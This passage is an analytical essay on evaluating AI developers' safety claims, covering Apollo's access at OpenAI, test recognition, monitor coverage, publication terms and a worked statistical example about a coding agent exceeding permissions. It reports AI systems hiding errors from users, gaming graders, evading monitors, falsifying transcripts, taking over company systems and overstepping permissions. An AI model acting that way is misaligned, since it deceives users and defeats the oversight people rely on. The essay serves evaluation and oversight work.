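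OpenAI has published a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users. Apollo could follow this up by checking whether attempts containing these instructions earned higher rewards. The instructions were aimed at users and not directly at OpenAI's controls, so whether they would count against the claim depends on the definition of subversion.

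Training could also encourage subversion without ever rewarding it. Apollo Research found in a July 2026 paper, summarised in its *A Science of Scheming*, that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models increases "reward-seeking", a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. A model that learned this from harmless tasks might later disable a monitor because it expected a reward for doing so. A search for cases where training rewarded subversion would miss that cause. Apollo can look for it by testing copies of the model saved at different stages of training, but proving it would require repeating some of the training with different rewards. The published terms promise computing power for independent tests but don't mention retraining.

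### Tests and internal use

Passing a set of tests would show only that those tests didn't elicit subversion. People are more interested in whether the model would subvert its safeguards when nobody was testing it. Models increasingly recognise tests, and Apollo found the highest rate of recognition it had yet seen in Meta's Muse Spark, which it assessed in May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

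Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone will grade them. To OpenAI's surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so Apollo can learn from comparing models even if it can't trust the absolute rates.

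Apollo could estimate how much confidence a clean result justifies by training some copies of a model to subvert safeguards and counting how many the tests expose. The copies would need to misbehave rarely and subtly, unlike the one in Anthropic's 2025 auditing trials. Apollo should also say in advance how strongly its tests may nudge a model to misbehave. In 2024 it found that several leading models could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal, and a developer could fairly reply that such nudging isn't ordinary use.

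The claim about internal use may already be false. During the Hugging Face attack, agents spent days trying to fool OpenAI's scorer, and some later took over parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could argue that the attack doesn't count as internal use because the agents were taking a test, ExploitGym. Since ExploitGym tested hacking skill, OpenAI could also exclude the attack from the claim about strong tests for subversion. The attack would then count against neither claim, though many people would consider it a clear counterexample. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and Apollo would also have to decide which claim, if any, each of the others is relevant to.

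Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods. A finding that models have not attempted subversion is therefore meaningful only if Apollo specifies which models and dates it covers and whether it includes agents being tested. Even then, a single attempt would refute the finding, so Apollo would learn more by asking how often attempts occurred.

It's also unclear how far Apollo can look beyond the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. If the monitors catch 80% of attempts, each independently, the chance that they miss all five of five attempts is only 0.03%. But a model that has learned to hide from the monitors could make all five unnoticed. Searching unflagged transcripts would help, as would reading what staff said to each other at the time about strange behaviour.

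Records of internal use can reveal behavior that tests miss. OpenAI disclosed in July that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI noticed this behavior because it was monitoring a small group of users. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access.

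### Whether subversion would show in the reasoning

The claim about detectability is the hardest to test if Apollo finds no subversion in training, tests or internal use, because it will then have no natural examples to check whether the reasoning behind subversion is detectable. It would have to create some, perhaps by training models to subvert their safeguards and hide it. If OpenAI's monitors caught all of 60 such attempts, the rule of three implies that they would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar ones. But a model that learned subversion through ordinary training might reason quite differently.

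Investigators also look for subversion partly by reading the model's reasoning. If that reasoning can be misleading, results that show no problem on the other three claims are much weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, about earlier joint work with Apollo, acknowledged that its results relied on being able to read and trust the reasoning. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. If the training report comes out first, as the order in the announcement suggests, readers won't yet know how easily Apollo could have missed subversion. It would be better to test detectability first, or at least to publish early detectability results with the training report.

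Apollo could check OpenAI's code and reward records to see whether the wording of a model's reasoning ever affected its reward, whereas METR had to rely on Anthropic's answers about Opus 4.

### Redactions, attestations and unanswered questions

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security for the OpenAI Foundation's board, will have access to the full reports and can speak to the evaluators directly. The committee can check whether the redacted evidence supports Apollo's published conclusions, though it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

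Information from conversations with staff has a stricter rule. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI issues an attestation, a formal confirmation that the information is correct, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this or look for a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses and the records don't settle it, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account, but it can say that OpenAI declined to issue an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

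This rule has some advantages, since engineers can be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company responsible for the answer. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate and damaging account out of a report if no document confirms it. Readers would learn much more from a refusal if Apollo could say what OpenAI wouldn't confirm, such as whether its monitors had run throughout the period.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has promised not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable, but an outsider can't easily check the reason without seeing the material. Apollo's reports will therefore list the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI withheld a month of monitoring records, Apollo could report that it had no answer for that month, rather than that it had found no attempts. Apollo has left a question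 unanswered before, when it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### Negotiations over publication

Evaluators had much less freedom to publish earlier in the year. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public account. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions.

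Even after the September pledges, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators inside the companies could publish as late as 5 October, people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with at least some evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone based at one company from working at another at the same time.

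Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from firms new to the work while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

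The agreements that followed are better than the terms METR had in the summer. Of the two main ones, METR's with Anthropic is stronger than Apollo's with OpenAI, because Anthropic has to justify a redaction under narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far without revealing what it covers. Apollo can explain the effect of a redaction, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence for a conclusion, so readers may have to take Apollo's conclusion on trust.

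### Whether the access is really employee-like

Many AI safety researchers say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

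The limits on staff contact are a particular problem for Apollo. OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else offers confidential research information, Apollo has to stop and go through OpenAI. So an employee who knew of an incident the monitors had missed would have to tell OpenAI before giving Apollo the details. OpenAI also recently dismissed three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, which could make others reluctant to come forward. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

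OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It says that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that the rules balance deep access with security and confidentiality. Those concerns are reasonable grounds for withholding customer records or model weights, but weaker grounds for choosing which employees evaluators may meet. Employees who already know the company's secrets are no more likely to leak them by talking to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

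Apollo shares some of the criticism. It says a truly independent evaluation requires the same access an employee has, even if the developer is trying to hide something, and the right to show the results to a suitable outside audience even if the developer objects. Apollo accepted less because it regards the pilot as a first step. That seems sensible as long as its reports state the limits clearly, which OpenAI has agreed to allow. Four months with training records should also reveal a lot that no outsider has been able to examine.

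Money and business ties raise further doubts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes an open letter from researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, which says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it doesn't meet that condition. Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work, though it says pooled or government money should replace this in the long term. OpenAI will pay Goodfire, which will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire resembles a contractor more than an auditor. METR covers its own costs, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's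 staff and investors.

### What audit laws could change

These arrangements are voluntary. In late September, WFAE reported that no law required outside evaluations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told WFAE that AI companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and that legal mandates would have to cover how extensive the evaluations should be. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

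Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with Congress, which Mowshowitz describes as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill. He considers Anthropic's draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and objects that it would override a significant part of state law. A federal law could therefore leave evaluators worse off if it replaced stricter state rules without giving evaluators rights of their own.

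A law would help evaluators most if it gave them the right to see relevant records and to publish their conclusions without the company's consent. Apollo could then include the July attack when it examined internal use, even if OpenAI had not agreed to let it cover that period.

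## How to judge answerability before designing an evaluation

In most of the eight cases, from driverless cars to evaluators inside OpenAI, someone could have predicted before the work began which part of the question would go unanswered, just by comparing what the question required with what the company had recorded and would release. This comparison has four possible results: the question is answerable now, answerable if narrowed, answerable if the developer records or releases more, or not answerable.

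A hypothetical example illustrates the checks. A company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a customer's computer. The company has just released a new version, and some customers suspect that it exceeds its permissions more often than the old one, for example by deleting files they had told it to leave alone.

### The eight cases compared

| Question | Evidence supplied | Design used | What it answered | What blocked the rest |
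|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are driverless cars safer than human drivers, and whose are safest? | Crash reports from every company, mileage from Waymo | Crash rates compared with those of human drivers nearby | Waymo has far fewer injury crashes per mile where it drives most | Competitors' mileage is unpublished, and deaths are too rare |
| How many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis? | OpenAI's percentages and an outline of its method | Automatic classifier on real conversations | OpenAI has an estimate that nobody outside can check | Unpublished error rates |
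| Do chatbots harm the people who use them? | Summaries of logs, donated chats, questionnaires | Classifiers, surveys, randomised trials | How often chats look risky, and average effects over a few weeks | No record of what happened to people later |
| Can a model help with something dangerous? | Anything from a public chatbot to permission to retrain | Prompting, retraining, blind tests | Retraining recovers abilities that prompting misses | Too little time and access, and no proof that a failed search was thorough |
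| Are Anthropic's risk reports right? | Full reports, staff answers, later internal data | Expert review | Some conclusions didn't follow from the evidence | Reviewers couldn't verify key facts, or publish much of what they saw |
| What is in data that the evaluator can't see? | Results of approved searches | Remote queries, sealed hardware | Broad patterns in documents and chats | No proof that the data were complete |
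| What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face, and why? | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them | What the agents did and how they collaborated | Training was out of scope, and OpenAI had shut down the main model |
| Do OpenAI's models secretly work against the company? | Training records, selected models, monitoring systems | Four months of work inside OpenAI | Nothing yet | Limits on staff contact, and misbehaviour that nobody notices |

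The cases differ most in what it would take to complete the answer. Waymo's competitors know their mileage and OpenAI could measure its classifier's error rates, so a few numbers would fill those gaps without revealing anything about any individual. But no company can now find out what happened to most people after they closed a chat. Testers looking for dangerous abilities or secret misbehaviour can have good access and still miss something, while reviewers of risk reports and private data mostly lacked proof that they had seen everything. Having more data did not always make a question easier to answer. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts and still couldn't explain how training had produced agents that behaved as they did, whereas one mileage figure per company would help a lot in ranking the robotaxis.

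### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues, who identified the four mismatches in the data on driverless cars, think that evaluators often go wrong by starting from the data they happen to have. Their "evaluation contract" is a written specification, not a legal agreement, in which the evaluator starts from the claim or decision and records five things before interpreting any data.

| What the evaluator specifies | Mistake it prevents | Entry for the coding agent |
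|---|---|---|
| The property in question, and why the measured events represent it | Counting events that say little about the property | Actions the customer hadn't permitted, not complaints |
| The opportunities for the event to happen | Comparing raw counts | Number of sessions with each version |
| The users, tasks and conditions covered | Stretching the result to other conditions | Ordinary use by paying customers over two months |
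| How the records were made, sorted and released | Mistaking a change in record-keeping for a change in behaviour | Which actions the software logs, and how a classifier labels them |
| Who controls the data and the comparison, and what they disclose | Trusting a comparison that an interested party could have tilted | The company holds the logs, and an outsider chooses the sample |

Lin and colleagues also want companies to plan for evaluation before they release a system. The coding company should therefore have filled in the right-hand column before it launched the new version.

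### Six properties of evaluable evidence

Srivastava and Sah's broader framework covers decisions about whether a system is safe enough to run and whether it is worth paying for. It lists six properties the evidence should have.

Three of the properties concern whether a company can produce the evidence. Observability means somebody can see the relevant outcomes, such as a deleted file. Attributability means an evaluator can separate the system's contribution from other causes, such as customers giving the new version harder work. Intervenability means the company can change the system to test an explanation or stop a failure, for instance by giving the new version to a random half of its customers or returning everyone to the old one.

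The other three concern whether anyone should believe the evidence. Verifiability requires that an independent party can inspect the evidence and repeat the analysis. Calibration requires that stated confidence matches how often the claims are right. Srivastava and Sah imagine two organisations that both say they are 95% confident in their systems' safety. One proves right 95% of the time and the other 65%, so the second organisation's statement is much less informative. Temporal validity requires that the evidence still applies to the system and its users today.

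They illustrate the loss of temporal validity with a formula in which confidence falls from its starting value, Conf₀, at a rate λ:

Conf(*t*) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀)).

If confidence starts at 0.9, the decision requires 0.8 and the decay rate λ is 0.05 a month, the evidence expires after ln(0.9/0.8) ÷ 0.05, or about 2.4 months. Srivastava and Sah say real decay is often less smooth. For a coding agent, decay would probably be abrupt, because results for one version may stay reliable for months and then lose most of their value on the day the company replaces that version.

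A serious weakness in one property limits how much the others help. For example, even with perfect logs, nobody can tell whether the new version is worse without separating its effect from that of harder tasks.

There seems to be no published application of either framework. Lin and colleagues call theirs conceptual and leave open how well it carries over from cars to other systems. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that theirs hasn't been validated against the results of real decisions. The contract is more useful for comparing two systems, because it specifies what to record, whereas two people could easily disagree about whether a system is "observable" enough. But an evaluator could complete all five entries for a sample of a thousand sessions, which is far too small to reveal a rare problem. The six properties add two useful questions, about whether the company can run an experiment and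 whether the evidence has expired. Srivastava and Sah say they don't address manipulated evidence, which is a serious gap now that AI agents have falsified entries in their own transcripts.

### Seven checks

Combining the frameworks with the problems in the eight cases gives a procedure:

1. State the claim and the decision it serves.
2. Name the evidence that would change your mind.
3. List the records and access that exist.
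4. Check whether the records are complete and accurate.
5. Check whether there are enough of them.
6. Check whether the comparison is fair.
7. Agree what the evaluator can publish.

### The claim and what would count against it

Government guidance also starts with purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It tells them to decide why they are evaluating, define exactly what they are measuring and say what they have left out. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute INESIA recommends that evaluators with limited time and access first establish which decision the result would affect.

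"Exceeds its permissions" needs a definition before anyone can count it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores "overreach" by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. That works for incidents that people can examine one at a time. Judging what the agent knew would be very hard across a million sessions, so the company uses a simpler definition and counts any action that the permissions in force did not allow, whatever the agent believed. The claim is then that a larger share of sessions contain such an action with the new version than with the old one.

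An earlier review estimated the old version's rate at about 1 session in 10,000. The company decides to withdraw the new version if the rate has doubled. It also has to accept in advance that the planned comparison could show a doubling. If a manager would attribute any increase to more adventurous customers, a simple comparison of logs wouldn't persuade that manager, and the company should plan a randomised comparison instead.

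### What the logs contain and what they miss

Suppose the company assigned its customers to the two versions at random and has logs of 600,000 sessions with each. The logs record the version, the task, every command and the permissions in force.

An evaluator needs the record of permissions, because the same command can be a violation in one session and routine in another. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that deleted tables from live company databases. A review found that developers had just created the tables as temporary workspace and intended to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorised. An evaluator who saw only the commands might have counted both deletions as violations. They would also miss a harmless-looking command that a customer had forbidden.

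Users' reactions are a poor measure of an agent's misbehaviour because users can't react to problems they don't notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study in which Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 real coding sessions for places where the user corrected, rejected or overrode the agent. This method would miss an agent that read a private file without the user noticing.

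The log also has to cover every way the agent could act. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents go beyond their instructions on harmless tasks, requires this before counting a test run, because the verdict can't account for actions the observer missed. The invented company's log might show the command that started a script but not the files the script deleted. As with the Hugging Face transcripts, an evaluator could check for gaps and false entries by comparing the log with a separate record, such as the log of a server that stores customers' code. If 300 actions from that record all appear in the company's logs, the logs are probably missing fewer than 1% of actions of that kind.

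### How many sessions the comparison needs

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of sessions with a violation under the old and new versions. The usual formula for the number of sessions needed with each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the versions were equally safe, chance would produce a "significant" difference one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.0001 and *p*₂ = 0.0002, the formula gives about 235,000 sessions per version.

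At that size, the evaluator would expect about 24 violations with the old version and 47 with the new one. The gap between those counts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 8.4, the square root of their total. The expected gap is 2.8 standard deviations, the sum of the 1.96 needed for significance and the 0.84 needed for power.

| Old rate | New rate | Sessions needed per version |
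|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 785,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |

Public data are far too small to measure the rarest behaviour in the table. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied would contain about two violations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 transcripts, some of them from the public dataset SWE-chat, and would contain about one. That paper could still measure a more common problem, in which the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. This happened in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and about 1,200 sessions per version would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate.

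Classifier errors raise the number of sessions needed. Suppose the company's classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. Most of its flags would be false, and an evaluator who compared only the two flag rates would need about 2.2 million sessions per version. If people read every flagged session and discard the false alarms, 262,000 sessions per version are enough. They would read only about 1,400 of the company's 1.2 million sessions.

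This assumes that the classifier catches the same share of violations from both versions. If it caught 90% of the old version's violations but only 60% of the new one's, a doubling would look like an increase of a third. The International Network recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. This works for common behaviour, but a random sample of a thousand sessions would probably contain no violations. The company would do better to plant a few hundred known violations by each version in the data and count how many the classifier finds.

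Violations may also cluster, because one customer's unusual settings can cause the same problem repeatedly. Suppose each customer contributes 20 sessions, and if one session has a violation, each of that customer's other 19 has a 5% chance of one too. The evaluator then needs 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many sessions. After also allowing for the missed violations, the total is about 510,000 sessions per version. The company has 600,000, so the question is still answerable.

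### A fair comparison

Without random assignment, an evaluator can easily mistake a difference between users for a difference between models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns that its comparisons between models are unreliable because each model worked on a different set of sessions, which were not randomly assigned.

The company also has to decide whether to compare only the models or the whole deployed systems, including their instructions, tools and permission prompts. The wording of permissions alone can change behavior substantially. In paired scenarios in *Overeager Coding Agents*, removing a statement of what the user had consented to raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1%.

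If random assignment is impossible, the evaluator can give both versions the same test tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed for a controlled comparison. It cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it retested models under the new conditions so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the measurement for progress.

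Tests need far fewer runs because the tasks can be designed to tempt the model to overstep. If the old version oversteps in 5% of runs and the new one in 10%, about 430 runs with each would be enough to detect the difference. But, as with the tests of ChatGPT on difficult conversations, the result wouldn't show how often the model oversteps in ordinary use, or whether that rate had doubled too.

A new model may also have seen the test during training. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, uses "evaluability" more narrowly, to study when test scores can be trusted despite this. Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only the model's answers to such a test can evaluate the model accurately only if a fairly small number of inputs make up most of real use. A transport company's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition, since many passengers ask how much a monthly pass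 costs. Coding tasks are much more varied, so the evaluator should write new ones. Talwar also shows that asking the model extra questions can sometimes help.

### Terms of publication

The evaluator and the company should agree on what the evaluator can publish before either sees the results. Otherwise the company can approve favourable results and find reasons to withhold unfavourable ones. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should explain why they developed a test, what risk it examines and which settings the results apply to.

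For the coding agent, the most important figures are the number of sessions with each version, the number flagged, the number reviewers confirmed, and the share of planted violations the classifier caught. None of these reveals a customer's code or helps a competitor copy the model. The evaluator should also be free to list questions it couldn't answer, as Apollo can at OpenAI. If the company refuses these terms, it may still learn whether to withdraw the new version, but its customers can't rely on the answer.

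### How missing records change the verdict

The question about the coding agent is answerable now, with complete logs, random assignment and 600,000 sessions per version. Three common defects would make it unanswerable.

Suppose the logs don't record the version. The evaluator may be able to guess it from the session date, but customers install updates at different times. If the guess is wrong for one session in five, the apparent rates become 1.2 and 1.8 in 10,000. This shrinks the gap by 40% and raises the number of sessions needed from 235,000 to about 654,000, before allowing for clustering or missed violations. If there is no way to guess the version, no number of unlabelled sessions would help. The developer could still make the question answerable by releasing other records, such as a list of when each customer updated, or by starting to label sessions and waiting for enough of them.

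Suppose the labels are fine, but the company moved everybody to the new version on the same day, and customers began giving it longer tasks. Both versions exceed their permissions in 0.5 per 10,000 short sessions and 3 per 10,000 long ones.

| | Short sessions | Long sessions | Overall rate of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
| New version | 40% | 60% | 2 in 10,000 |

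The overall rate doubles although the new version is no worse at either kind of task. Under its own rule, the company would withdraw it for no good reason. Anthropic had a similar problem when it studied its coding agent, Claude Code. It thought part of a change in how the agent worked might have come from people returning from a holiday break and replacing hobby projects with more tightly defined work.

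The coding company's question can be answered if it is narrowed to tasks of the same length. The company has 120,000 long sessions with the old version and 360,000 with the new one, which is enough to detect a doubling on long tasks. The answer would still be less certain than one from a randomised comparison, because the long tasks themselves may have become riskier.

Missing permission records are the most damaging defect. If an evaluator can see that the agent deleted a file but not whether the customer had allowed it, they can't count violations. If the permissions are in a settings file on each customer's computer, the company could ask customers to share past copies. If nobody kept them, the question can't be answered for past sessions. The company could start recording permissions and run both versions again. If it can no longer run the old version, it can never compare the two, but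 it can still measure the new version's violation rate and compare the next release against it.

### Whether the checks give developers an excuse

A company that doesn't want an evaluation could use these checks to refuse one by claiming that the question is unanswerable. Outsiders would struggle to dispute this because the company holds the records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI's terms with Apollo already let OpenAI withhold information on grounds that include "technical infeasibility". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed say that the company's arrangements with evaluators make it easy to hide things.

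The checks are useful because they produce a specific list of missing data. A company can easily say that a comparison isn't feasible, but that answer is harder to defend when the evaluator has asked only for version labels, permission settings and the classifier's error rates. The company then has to release each item, start recording it or give a reason for refusing. Sometimes the list has only one item. Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. The institute could have checked this if OpenAI had given it a working copy of the final configuration and time to test it. Where the records don't exist, the list shows the company which ones to start keeping. METR has asked AI companies to log incidents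 of misbehaviour systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

This reply works only if somebody outside the company can see and publish the list. A company could also make a question unanswerable by demanding too much precision. If it insisted on detecting a 10% increase in violations instead of a doubling, the study would need more than 16 million sessions per version. The people who rely on the result should help decide how large a difference matters, and an outsider should check the sample size calculation.

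A verdict of "not answerable" also shouldn't count in the developer's favour. Under Srivastava and Sah's rule, it is a reason to wait or take precautions. The coding company doesn't need to know the exact rate of violations to require a customer's approval before the agent deletes anything from a live database. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* describes two deletions that turned out to be harmless, but still identifies the lack of an independent check before deletion as part of the danger.
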